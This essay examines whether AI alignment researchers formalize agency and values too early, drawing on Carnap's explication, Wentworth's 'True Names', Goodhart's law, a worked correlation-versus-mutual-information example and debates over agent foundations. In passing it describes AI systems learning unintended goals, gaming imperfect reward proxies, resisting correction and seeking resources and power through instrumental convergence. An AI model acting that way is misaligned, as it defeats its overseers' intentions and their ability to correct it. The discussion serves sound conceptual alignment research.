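# Mathematizing agency and values too early: the risk of a fixed conceptual frame

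## What does it mean to mathematize a concept too early?

To mathematize, or formalize, a concept is to replace an informal idea with a mathematical definition from which people can derive results. In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, the concepts at issue are mostly "agent", "goal" and "value". Some researchers want exact definitions of these as soon as possible. Others think that if a definition is written before anyone understands the concept, every later question will be framed in its terms, and those terms will be hard to abandon. They would first look for a ballpark account, an informal description that is roughly right about which things matter and how they relate.

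AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what people want. Agent foundations is the part of it that seeks a general, mostly mathematical theory of agents, meaning things that act in pursuit of goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published its first research agenda under that name in 2014. In *2018 update our new research directions*, MIRI's director, Nate Soares (2018), called the purpose of such work "deconfusion", which means getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides (8 would equal 0). At twenty, he no longer got confused in this way. The best mathematicians of 1700 had, and he did not think he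 was their equal, but he could learn the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

Soares thought that nobody had yet done this for agents. If someone pressed him on what he meant by "optimization", or by "aiming" a powerful system at a task, he would have to take care not to talk nonsense. For example, the chess program Deep Blue seems harmless however much computing power it has, because it reasons about a chessboard and never about the world. But Soares could not explain what makes reasoning count as being about the world. It can't require a correct picture of the world, since hunter-gatherers reasoned well enough while believing that spirits filled the forest, and he could not say why their muddled thoughts represent reality when a chessboard does not. Arguments about AI risk constantly use terms that raise this kind of problem. Anyone who predicts that a system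 will pursue the wrong goal, or resist correction, is relying on some account of what it is to have a goal.

### How an informal concept becomes an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the general procedure explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). It replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves some theoretical purpose better. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) sets out its two steps in detail. The first is to pick one sense of an ambiguous word and list cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't. This step has to stay informal because the old concept has no exact definition. Carnap advised making the old concept "as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples" (quoted in De Benedetto, 2023). The second step, taken only after the first, is to write rules for the new concept in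 the vocabulary of the theory that will use it.

Carnap's stock example is fish. The everyday word suits a fishmonger. Zoologists put a narrower concept in its place, *piscis*, which Brun, simplifying, gives as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", and whales, which ordinary speakers had counted as fish, dropped out. Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- **Similarity:** the new concept can stand in for the old one in the contexts that matter.
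- **Exactness:** its rules of use are more precise.
- **Fruitfulness:** people can state many general laws with it.
- **Simplicity:** among candidates that do well on the other three, the simplest wins.

*Piscis* gives up some similarity over the whales and gets fruitfulness in return.

Explication doesn't require mathematics. Brun counts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, written in plain English, as an explication. But mathematics is often the easiest way to be exact, and Carnap observed that many sciences moved from a plain category ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a number (25 degrees). Values could follow the same sequence, from "good" to "better than" to a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. One dispute is whether values have enough structure to be represented by a utility function.

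Carnap's main example, the idea that evidence confirms a theory, shows both what can go wrong and what mathematics can do about it. The logician Carl Hempel found in 1945 that apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Two are enough to show this. One is that evidence confirms any theory that entails it, and the other is that evidence which confirms a theory also confirms whatever follows from the theory. Suppose the evidence is that it rained in Vienna, and the theory is "it rained in Vienna and Mars has two moons". The theory entails the evidence, so the rain confirms the theory. The theory also entails that Mars has two moons, so the rain confirms that as well.

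The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, resolves the conflict by distinguishing two senses of "confirms". Let $P(H)$ be the probability of a hypothesis $H$, and $P(H \mid E)$ its probability given the evidence $E$. Evidence confirms a hypothesis *absolutely* if $P(H \mid E)$ is above some threshold, and *incrementally* if $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. A test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis only incrementally. The first truism holds for incremental confirmation because, if $H$ entails $E$, then $P(H \mid E) = P(H)/P(E)$, which exceeds $P(H)$ whenever $P(H)$ is above 0 and $P(E)$ is below 1. The second truism holds for absolute confirmation because whatever follows from a hypothesis is at least as probable as the hypothesis. Neither sense satisfies both truisms, so the argument about Mars fails.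 Carnap admitted in the second edition that he had conflated the two senses in parts of the first.

Both sides of the alignment dispute could cite this example. An author who had chosen one formula for "confirms" before noticing that the word has two uses would have left out half the concept. But it is hard to imagine anyone separating the two uses so cleanly without the notation.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's method. To replace a concept, he wrote, is "to change the subject" and leave the original problem where it was. Carnap replied that many of the original problems came from vague language and deserved to disappear. This seems right for fish, but the objection is stronger for human values. If engineers build a powerful system to pursue the replacement, the system won't pursue anything the definition left out, so the definition must be much closer to the original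 concept than Carnap required. This requirement is behind what the researcher John Wentworth calls a True Name, a formulation that still captures the concept under strong optimization.

### Four ways for a definition to be at fault

Critics of a formal definition tend to run several complaints together, and the remedies differ.

The simplest complaint is that the definition is wrong, meaning that it misclassifies cases the theory needs to get right and gains nothing that makes up for the loss. A definition of fish that excluded sharks for no gain would be wrong in this way. Excluding whales was not this kind of error, because zoology benefited from it. Counterexamples expose a wrong definition, and waiting longer does not help.

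A definition is premature if its author fixed it before anyone knew which features of the concept it had to keep, which amounts to skipping Carnap's first step. Such a definition may turn out to be correct by luck, but nobody can yet tell whether it is.

A definition can also be unnecessary. In Carnap's view, a concept needs explication only when it is too unclear for the purpose at hand. Even if an unnecessary definition contains no mistakes, it wastes time and can look like progress.

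Alignment researchers do not all draw these distinctions in the same way. In an online exchange about deconfusion, one participant said formalism could unkindly be called "premature" if it captures the intended idea imperfectly, and "unnecessary" if it may not usefully capture the idea at all. He argued that productive research will produce a good deal of both, because researchers write definitions down to check whether they understand as much as they think. That seems right, but his usage makes nearly every first draft in science premature. It is better to separate the question of when a concept is formalized from how well the definition fits, because even a rather good definition can do harm if researchers stop looking for a better one, while a poor one does little harm if they treat it as a draft.

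The remaining fault lies with the user, who may apply a good definition outside the range where it works. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine Alexei, who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching pixels. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's mathematical model AIXI describes this sort of player. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, so she cannot store a full model of it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it. AIXI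 does not cover her. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI itself does not appear in any of the environments it considers. The error lies in drawing conclusions about Emmy from a theory of Alexei, not in Hutter's mathematics.

It can be hard to tell whether a concept was mathematized too early or the mathematics just has a limited range. Much of the theory of agents assumes an expected utility maximizer, which picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In *We are confused about agency*, an online essay by someone close to agent foundations, and in the discussion under it, the essayist holds that this assumption works well for ideal agents and sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory for agents with limited computing power. An objector takes the same limitation as a clue that a much better paradigm can be found. If the objector is right, researchers settled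 on expected utility too soon, but if the essayist is right, it is a good tool with a limited range.

### The comparison with reference frames

People who worry about mathematizing a concept too early often speak of a "frame". In physics, a reference frame is the coordinate system used to describe motion. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second in the frame of the carriage and 31 in the frame of the platform. Both figures are equally correct. The rule $x' = x - vt$, where $v$ is the speed of the train, converts positions measured along the track into positions measured along the carriage, and it can be reversed. Near the speed of light a different rule applies, which is just as exact. A physicist who picks an awkward frame therefore loses only some convenience.

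A frame is the set of basic terms and assumptions people use to ask questions about agents. According to *a phylogeny of agents*, some users see a large language model as a conversational partner, computer scientists see it as a statistical pattern-matcher, and market analysts see it as a strategic actor. The essay takes up a proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind that agency is frame-dependent, meaning that whether something counts as an agent, and what kind, depends on the analytical frame applied to it. Speed is frame-dependent too, so the comparison with physics holds up to this point.

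The analogy with frames of reference fails because no formula converts the market analyst's description of a language model into the computer scientist's, in the way that subtracting 30 converts platform speeds into carriage speeds. No formula turned "fish" into *piscis* either. Someone had to look at whales again and decide whether to include them. Brun lists this among the limits of explication, since the method presupposes an account of how two systems of concepts relate but does not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Howard Stein with a further objection, that judging which of two replacement concepts serves a purpose better requires a language other than that of either. People who have only one formal vocabulary would lack a separate language in which to compare it with another.

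That is the strongest reason to take lock-in seriously, where lock-in means that a frame has become hard to leave even for people who see its faults. It is also a reason not to exaggerate it, because everyone still has ordinary language and can use it, with some effort, to object that a definition has left something out.

Einstein's revision of the concepts of space and time may be a closer parallel than a change of coordinates. The objector to *We are confused about agency* argues that physicists before Einstein could have pointed to many equations that used both concepts and predicted accurately, and would still have been wrong to think the concepts were sound. The essayist answers that Einstein seems to have started from a definite problem with the existing theory, the fact that light has the same speed in every steadily moving frame. He says the comparison would fit the history better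 if a metaphysician had invented special relativity by reasoning about time from first principles.

### Formalize early, or find the ballpark first

People who favor formalizing early use definitions to test their ideas. They write a definition down, work out its consequences, and revise it if those are absurd. A vague idea can't fail in this instructive way. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes days spent reading mathematics and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and he says the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He doesn't think experiments would help, because he needs to understand facts he already has. His model is the theory of computation. Alan Turing was trying to understand a real phenomenon in his 1936 paper, and Altair doubts that experiments resolved any of the difficulties. Altair is also fairly sure that a few concepts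 in this area, such as that of an agent that accepts correction, reflect real divisions in nature. If so, a series of imperfect definitions could converge on them.

Those who want a ballpark account first would put the same effort into examples, cases where intuitions conflict, and what the concept is for. They doubt that revision will catch the worst errors. Deriving consequences from a definition can expose contradictions among the features it includes, but leaving a feature out may produce no contradiction or odd theorem, and researchers grow attached to definitions they have built. They also doubt that computation is a good precedent. In a long critical comment under Altair's essay, a commenter suggests that it may be close to a one-off, an intuitive idea that happened to formalize beautifully when many others have not. Waiting also carries a risk, because an informal account can be loose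 enough for people to agree on it and mean different things. Soares recalls that in 1998, conversations about AI risk often went in circles.

Most participants hold some mixture of the two views. Demski and Garrabrant belong to the formal tradition, but their survey of the obstacles to a theory of Emmy is deliberately informal. Soares, whose institute proved theorems, admires Michael Faraday for making sense of electromagnetism through intuitions he could not formalize, and James Clerk Maxwell for later turning them into equations. By the end of the online exchange over "premature" formalism, both sides agreed that anyone who has completely deconfused a concept should be able to write it as a mathematical model or a program. One side added that some purposes do not require going that far, and the other that researchers find out what they have not understood by attempting it.

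## Why do some researchers want exact definitions early?

The main argument for exact definitions is that a system that optimizes very hard for something will find any gap between that thing and its builders' description of it. John Wentworth makes this argument in *Why Agent Foundations* (2022). He starts with what he calls the obvious stupid idea for aligning an AI, which is to have people label plans and outcomes as good or bad, then train a system to bring about the ones labeled good.

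This can go wrong in two ways. People will label some bad things as good, so training will favor whatever looks good to them. Even if the labels were perfect, the system could learn to pursue something that merely correlated with them during training. (Wentworth compares this to humans, who use condoms even though evolution selected them for reproducing.) Neither problem looks terrible at first, because the system behaves roughly as intended in situations close to its training. Both become serious when it optimizes harder and reaches different kinds of situations.

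According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure strongly. Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and the factory made big lumps of steel.

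Experiments partly support Goodhart's law. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that learn to increase a reward. Across a wide range of environments and reward functions, they found that optimizing an imperfect reward past some critical point often made performance on the true objective worse. But a program that maximizes its score in the Atari game Breakout becomes superhumanly good at the game, and the score remains a decent measure of its skill because the program can't affect anything outside the game. So the damage seems to depend on how much the optimizer can affect.

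Wentworth argues against the common conclusion that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that nobody can escape Goodhart's law. His counterexample is a piece of secure electronic equipment that gives off a faint radio signal. If its designers ensure only that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever adversary can still recover the internal signals from more complicated statistical patterns. If they ensure that it has zero *mutual information* with the internal signals, he says, no amount of effort will let the adversary learn anything about them from the radio signal. A True Name is a mathematical formulation that holds up under this kind of pressure. If powerful AI systems will put people's descriptions of what they want under comparable pressure, alignment needs True Names too.

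He would settle for less than a formula for human values, and hopes for a "pointer" from which a system could work out what people value. Similarly, markets in which sellers have reputations produce usable nails without anyone writing down what makes a nail good. A True Name for corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, might also be enough. For the second problem, where a system learns the wrong goal, researchers would want True Names for "optimizer" and "goal" so that they could inspect a trained system for goals nobody intended.

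People can also find a sound method by luck. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a new random key as long as each message, looked obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people have been wrong about other ciphers and about markets, often disastrously. Wentworth expects a misaligned AI to look fine at first, so without a True Name its makers might discover the mistake too late.

One reader asked why alignment needs True Names when other AI research gets by without them. In the standard models, "agents" take "actions" and receive "rewards", and probably none of these terms is a True Name. Wentworth's argument implies that the difference is how strongly future systems will optimize, which is a disputed prediction. Another reader described this as an unknown value on a scale. At zero, ordinary training produces aligned systems. At higher values engineers need increasingly good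 oversight, and True Names become necessary only at the far end. Anyone who expects a value in the middle has less reason to seek exact definitions early.

### What "wanting an apple" turns out to involve

Readers also asked why a search for the True Name of human values should turn into a search for the True Names of world models, abstraction and embeddedness. Wentworth answered with an invented conversation. A philosopher starts to pose a puzzle about Alice and Bob, who both want an apple, and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what "wanting" is mathematically. The philosopher suggests a utility function, which the researcher finds somewhat dubious but "in the right ballpark". The researcher takes it to mean that, all else equal, Alice accepts any trade that gets her the apple and refuses any trade that loses it. The philosopher objects that wanting isn't purely a matter of behavior,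 but drops the point for now.

The researcher next tries to write the case as a Python program and has to decide what the utility function takes as its input. On the standard theory, the inputs are random variables in Alice's model of the world, so she needs such a model. The researcher knows the rule for updating the model's probabilities, but nothing in that rule makes the variable labeled "apple" correspond to an apple. Without that correspondence, Alice wants a certain pattern in her own sense data. The researcher also has to say what an actual apple is. This is close to the question that Soares could not answer about Deep Blue, and the researcher reaches it after a few lines of attempted code.

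One reader thought the researcher was being pedantic, since the apple only stands for something desirable. A program could represent it as an object with a single property, its owner, and set Alice's utility to 1 if she owns it and 0 otherwise. That program would run and would be good enough for a puzzle about sharing, but it would be useless to an engineer whose robot has to fetch an apple, because the programmer has assumed the link between the variable and the fruit.

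The conversation makes a good case that coding an idea exposes questions that ordinary speech hides, but it doesn't show that coding answers them. It also contains a small example of what the other side fears. The philosopher's objection that wanting isn't purely behavioral is serious, but after he waives it, nobody raises it again.

Wentworth has another reason for studying neighboring concepts together, which is that a stable relation between several concepts is evidence for all of them. Someone in 1665 who wanted the True Name of force could have measured it by how far a spring stretches, but he would have needed a reason to expect that measure to work elsewhere. Much of the modern confidence in "force" comes from its reliable relation to mass and acceleration, and in 1665 acceleration still needed a definition of its own.

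### Correlation and mutual information, worked through

The radio example condenses a longer story that Wentworth posted in 2021, under the username johnswentworth, in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions*. The statistician Karl Pearson proposes measuring how much information one variable contains about another by squaring their correlation coefficient. To keep military messages secret, Bell Telephone's engineers ensure that anything outsiders can observe has zero correlation with the message. A few years later, an unhappy colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs then suggests using mutual information instead. The story is a fable, so it illustrates a kind of failure but isn't evidence of how common such failures are.

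The correlation coefficient of two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\rho(X,Y) = \frac{E[XY] - E[X]\,E[Y]}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

where $E$ stands for the average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It runs from −1 to 1, and it picks up how far $Y$ rises or falls along a straight line as $X$ rises.

Mutual information starts from entropy,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

which is the average number of bits (binary digits) that a sender needs to communicate the value of $X$, using the best possible code over many messages. Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the average number of bits the sender still needs if the receiver already knows $Y$. The mutual information is the saving:

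$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Now let the secret $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $Y = X^2$ be what leaks. For these three values, $XY = X^3 = X$, so $E[XY] = E[X] = 0$. Since $E[Y] = \tfrac{2}{3}$, the numerator of the correlation formula, $E[XY] - E[X]E[Y]$, is $0 - 0 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$, and the correlation is zero. $Y$ falls as $X$ goes from −1 to 0 and rises by the same amount as $X$ goes from 0 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

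But the leak is large. Without $Y$, the sender needs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits to communicate $X$. Suppose the receiver knows $Y$. One time in three, $Y$ is 0, so $X$ must be 0 and the sender sends nothing. Otherwise $Y$ is 1, so $X$ is either −1 or 1, and the sender needs one bit to say which. On average the sender needs $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx 0.667$ bits, so the mutual information is $1.585 - 0.667 = 0.918$ bits. Seeing $Y$ raises an enemy's chance of guessing $X$ correctly from one in three to two in three.

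Bell's engineers could patch the first design by also requiring that various functions of $X$ and $Y$ be uncorrelated. A test that included squares would have caught the leak here, because $X^2$ and $Y$ are perfectly correlated. But catching the next leak might require a different function, and the list would keep growing. A reader of the essay observed that requiring zero correlation between *every* function of $X$ and every function of $Y$ amounts to requiring zero mutual information.

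### What makes a definition ad hoc

For Wentworth, a definition is ad hoc if someone chose the formula for its sensible properties but other formulas have those properties too. Squared correlation, for example, is 0 when there is no information, and a value of 1 means that knowing one variable is enough to know the other exactly. It is also symmetric, so $X$ gives as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ gives about $X$, and it is easy to calculate.

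Many other formulas share these properties. Wentworth suggests raising $e$ to the power of each variable before taking the correlation, which gives $\rho(e^X, e^Y)^2$. In the example above, this formula gives about 0.066 where Pearson's gives 0. The sensible properties give no reason to prefer either number.

Shannon's argument leaves no such choice, because once somebody defines information as the number of bits that knowing $Y$ would save in communicating $X$, the formula follows, apart from a couple of approximations. Wentworth borrows an analogy from another researcher, Adam Shimi, in which the intuitive requirements are a set of equations and the definition is the solution. If there is exactly one solution, any further property people expect of information must either hold for that definition or be a mistake in their intuitions. If there are many solutions and somebody picks one for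 convenience, there is little reason to expect it to have the further property. Keeping messages secret was one such property, and correlation lacked it.

Being ad hoc is different from lacking rigor. Newton and Leibniz used infinitely small quantities, which had no rigorous foundation for centuries. Wentworth thinks these quantities were at first less ad hoc than the rigorous limits that replaced them, because they were closer to the intuitive idea.

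A formula that looks ad hoc can also turn out later to be justified. One reader complained that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, looked ad hoc, since the plain average distance also measures spread and squares just seem easier to work with. Others replied that the variances of independent quantities add up. For example, if two fair coins each pay 1 or −1, each has a variance of 1, and their total, which is −2, 0, 0 or 2 with equal chance, has a variance of 2. The plain average distance is 1 for each coin and still 1 for the total. More importantly, the distribution of the sum of many independent copies of a quantity depends almost entirely on the quantity's mean and variance, so variance is the right measure of spread for that purpose. Someone who had adopted it for convenience would have chosen well before knowing the reason. This is some encouragement to people who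 formalize early, though it doesn't show which of their own formulas will turn out the same way.

Wentworth calls for True Names in his 2021 essay, but he doesn't think researchers should rush to write formulas. He quotes the physicist John Wheeler's advice never to calculate until you know the answer, and says he has spent months pushing symbols around without getting anywhere. Intuition has to guide the search because there are far too many possible definitions to try one by one. *Math That Clicks* recommends a check in the opposite direction, that someone who reads only the mathematics should be able to tell which concept it stands for. Both accounts put a good deal of informal work before the definition. Wentworth adds that this work has gone far enough when the intuitive arguments leave only one candidate.

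### Does the example hold up?

Several readers doubted that mutual information is the True Name of information. One gave the example of feeding a random number $X$, and then $X + 1$, into a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly undo. The two outputs share a lot of mutual information, but if someone deletes $X$, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find or use the link. Much practical encryption relies on this kind of difficulty. Mutual information therefore counts a leak that an enemy can't exploit, which is the opposite of the problem with correlation, which missed an exploitable leak.

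Another reader pointed out that learning whether a number from 1 to 10 is odd or even provides one bit, as does learning whether it is above or below 5½. If a decision depends on roughly how big the number is, only the second bit helps. Wentworth replied that rough size matters to people because it affects more of the world. The approximate height of a brick wall determines whether a bookshelf fits and whose yard is in the shade, whereas hardly anything depends on whether the number of rows of bricks is even. If so, usefulness depends on facts about the world that Shannon's formula leaves out. Shannon's requirement does single out one formula, but the uniqueness argument can't establish that the requirement was the right one for the job. Somebody still had to decide to count bits and to ignore how much computing is needed.

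A third reader called Wentworth's claim about the radio flatly wrong, because an adversary may have a second source. Suppose the key and the device's electricity use are independent random bits, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so the radio signal has zero mutual information with the key. Yet an adversary who monitors both the radio and the power supply can work out the key. The engineers can handle this case by applying the definition to everything that leaks, since the two leaks together share one full bit with the key. But to do that they need to know what leaks, and they can't learn that from a definition of information.

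The longest exchange was about measurement. Nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is zero. Suppose someone flips two independent fair coins three times each, and both come up heads, heads, tails. Treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gives a mutual information of 0.918 bits, the same as in the example above, but the true value is 0. The objector added that exact zero almost never occurs in physical devices. Defenders answered that designers don't work from samples alone. They compared this to programming, where no program can decide for every other program whether it will run forever, but programmers can still avoid infinite loops because they choose what they write. The objector rejected the comparison, arguing that engineers know a physical device only through finite observation.

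Wentworth's own reply was that Goodhart problems come from failures of generalization and not from approximation. Let $u$ be the true utility of an outcome and $u'$ a proxy that is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from it, for any outcome at all. Let $x^*$ be the outcome with the highest true utility and $x'$ the one with the highest proxy score. Then

$$u(x') \;\ge\; u'(x') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u'(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

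The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one uses the fact that $x'$ has the highest proxy score. So optimizing the proxy, however hard, costs at most $2\varepsilon$. The worst case can happen. If plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 8, a proxy that is off by 1 in opposite directions rates both at 9, and the optimizer may pick B. In the nail factory something else went wrong. The number of nails was a fair guide for ordinary nails and then was not even roughly right for tiny ones. (A small error everywhere is enough for safety but not always necessary. If extreme true utility is easier to reach than extreme error, hard selection on the proxy can still work.)

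This reply saves the example but changes what the argument supports. The bound requires only that $u'$ be nowhere badly wrong, not that it be exact or even mathematical. A rough account of human values could therefore satisfy it where an exact formula with one severe error would not. People who want a ballpark account first could accept all of this, but they would find it hard to show that an informal account is nowhere badly wrong, even in situations nobody has thought of, whereas a proof can cover such situations without anyone listing them.

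Scott Garrabrant, one of the two researchers behind *Embedded Agency*, mostly agreed with Wentworth but objected to the essay's original description of a True Name as a "sufficiently precise" formulation. Garrabrant said that on one understanding precision is the opposite of generality, and that True Names seem if anything anti-precise. He thought robustness to optimization was much closer, but probably a consequence of whatever makes something a True Name. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that robustness was not the True Name of True Names. So the central idea in the case for exact definitions has only a rough definition so far.

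Whether human values have a True Name is disputed. One reader argued that values are messy, as is anything people could use to point at them. Wentworth answered that things tend to look messy until someone finds the right description. As an undergraduate, he argued with his adviser that biology was inherently messy, and he now says he was completely wrong. He says it would count against his view if many capable people with strong incentives looked for a clean formulation and failed. But he considers the skill of finding one so rare that past failures prove little, which makes his view hard to test at present.

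### Studying agents without experiments

Altair's essay *Agent foundations* goes further by addressing where the definitions should come from. He can't experiment on very powerful agents because they don't exist, and he thinks building one to find out would be fatally dangerous. In his view, existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand. He also thinks the usual order of inquiry is reversed. Chemists observe what matter does and look for the laws behind it, which takes a lot of data because so many different laws are possible. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to work out their consequences. For example, they want to know what fraction of systems will undergo "instrumental convergence", which means coming to seek things like resources and power because these help with almost any goal.

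Altair accepts that working this out takes some experience of the world. He thinks Archimedes could not have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in his life pointed him toward computing machines, but that people in Charles Babbage's time could have, even without transistors. Researchers today have dealt with agents for decades, and Altair believes this gives them enough data. He also cites cosmologists, who worked out the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and nuclear physicists, who got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. These precedents give his argument less support than it needs, because both groups had data even though they lacked one decisive experiment. Cosmologists had telescopes, and nuclear physicists had years of laboratory measurements.

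The critic who doubted that computation is a typical case, writing from a now-anonymous account, also objected to how precedents are chosen in general, because people remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and never hear about the far larger amount that didn't. The critic considered elegance a poor guide because infinitely many short, attractive sets of rules fail to describe the universe, and a theory that resembles the true one can still be far from correct.

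The critic's other point seems harder to answer. Researchers can already test a theory of agents on humans and current AI models, and the models are easy to query. If the theory doesn't help explain either, it's unclear why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous systems. Researchers also don't know how well the definition of an agent fits those systems, and no theorem about agents can settle that. Humans, for example, fit the definition only in some respects.

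Under the same essay, the commenter aysja listed concepts that came largely from thought, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. The commenter accepted that these successes are a selected sample, but said the same is true of successful experiments, since most experiments also come to nothing. In aysja's view, a low success rate does not rule out an approach, partly because the choice should depend on the problem and partly because the rate ignores how valuable the successes were. The critic answered that aysja's list mixed up philosophy with mathematics, and that the theories on it survived because scientists checked them against observation and threw out the errors.

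The reply about base rates refutes the claim that mathematical theorizing is hopeless. It doesn't show that anyone can skip checking theories against the world, but Altair turned out not to believe that either. He explained that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more. The remaining dispute was largely about how long a theory may go untested, which depends in part on how soon very powerful systems arrive.

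Another reader recalled that Turing had devised his machines to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to help anyone build computers, and Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version of the history. A more sympathetic reader suggested that agents might resemble the systems that complexity researchers study, where some theorems hold but much of the behavior can only be found by simulation and observation. A skeptic compared agent foundations to string theory and asked for one testable prediction. A researcher in the field replied that he had predicted that large language models, with no extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from the "universal distribution", which gives more weight to the output of shorter programs, much as AIXI does. This prediction could have failed, but apparently it held. He described the connection as very loose, and people can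 learn little from it about goals or values.

### Definitions that fail where people can see

The more modest argument for formalizing early is that an explicit definition can fail instructively, which does not depend on finding a True Name. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010) has a small example. A prime number $p$ is called "special" if $p+2$ and $p+4$ are also prime. One of these three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3, which gives 3, 5 and 7. Because the definition is explicit, one line of arithmetic is enough to reject it. An informal notion of "specially placed primes" could have stayed in use for much longer.

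In the discussion of True Names, one participant made the same argument about proofs. A proof from stated assumptions rules out a large class of problems at once, even ones nobody has thought of. If the conclusion turns out to be false anyway, at least one assumption is false, so people know where to look. Suppose the engineers prove that an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the key, assuming the radio is the only leak, and the enemy still gets the key. They would have good reason to check the power supply, whereas with only a general feeling that the device was secure, they would hardly know where to begin.

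It also helps to know in which direction a definition errs, a lesson that the reader who proposed the hash example drew from it. If the test is zero correlation, a leaky design can pass as safe. Mutual information, measured over everything that leaks, errs the other way because it includes links that no real attacker could exploit. An engineer who cares about secrecy can tolerate the second kind of error.

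All this depends on some case exposing the error. Arithmetic exposed it for the special primes, and in the Bell fable exposing it took an enemy and several years. A definition of human values could also fail late, after engineers have built a powerful system to pursue it, and Wentworth himself argues that such a system would look fine until it failed. So researchers have to find the errors earlier, through proofs, thought experiments or tests on weaker systems. Altair relies mainly on proofs and thought experiments. His critic objects that these test a theory against its own assumptions and its author's intuitions, so an error shared by both would survive.

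## How could an early definition become hard to leave?

According to the lock-in argument, an early definition discourages people from looking for its errors and makes those errors harder to fix. This combines several arguments, some about individual researchers, some about sets of concepts that depend on each other, and some about whole fields. Some of these arguments could be right even if others are wrong, and they lead to different predictions.

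### A formula takes the concept's place

Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from a doctorate in theoretical computer science, described in 2021 how someone with that training can go wrong when trying to clarify a concept. Informal work is discouraging, because an argument that seemed clear last week may fail when a colleague finds a weak step, or when two people turn out to mean different things by a term. Mathematicians have systematic ways to check their work, and they can rely on a result once it is proved. So the researcher hurries to write down a formula and studies that instead. Proving things about the formula feels like real work, and in their relief the researcher may not check carefully whether it fits the concept they wanted to understand.

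Shimi had done this himself. He was studying goal-directedness, the degree to which a system pursues a goal, and he posted what he first called a behavioral definition of it. The rewritten version, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, assumes that we know everything a program would do in a large but finite set of environments. A goal specifies which states to reach in each environment, and four numbers describe how the program relates to it. The first is the goal's complexity. The second is how often the program reaches the goal, reduced if random actions would easily reach it too. The third is efficiency, so a program that takes 8 steps where 4 would do scores 0.5. The fourth is "explainability", which measures how closely the program's actions match those that a system trained to pursue the goal would favor.

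A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on some question. For example, if you flip a coin ten times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds nothing. John Wentworth objected in the comments that Shimi had given reasons to think his numbers were relevant, but no reason to think they were sufficient. Shimi agreed but still thought the formulas were a productive place to start.

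Wentworth then looked at the formula for explainability, which uses the values that the trained system assigns to the available actions. Adding the same constant to all of these values changes the score but not the system's preferences. A simplified version of the formula, which divides the program's shortfall by the value of the best action, shows the problem. If the best action is worth 10 and the program takes one worth 8, the shortfall is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Adding 90 to every value makes it 2 out of 100, or 2%. The goal now seems to explain the program much better, although neither has changed. Wentworth said that anyone who optimized hard for a good score would end up adding a big constant.

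After a private conversation, Shimi accepted the criticism and began looking for arguments that would leave only one possible formula for each property. The exchange also prompted Wentworth to write his essay on ad hoc definitions, with its story about Bell Telephone. Shimi later admitted to the related mistake of writing an essay arguing that he could clarify goal-directedness without looking at what people needed the concept for.

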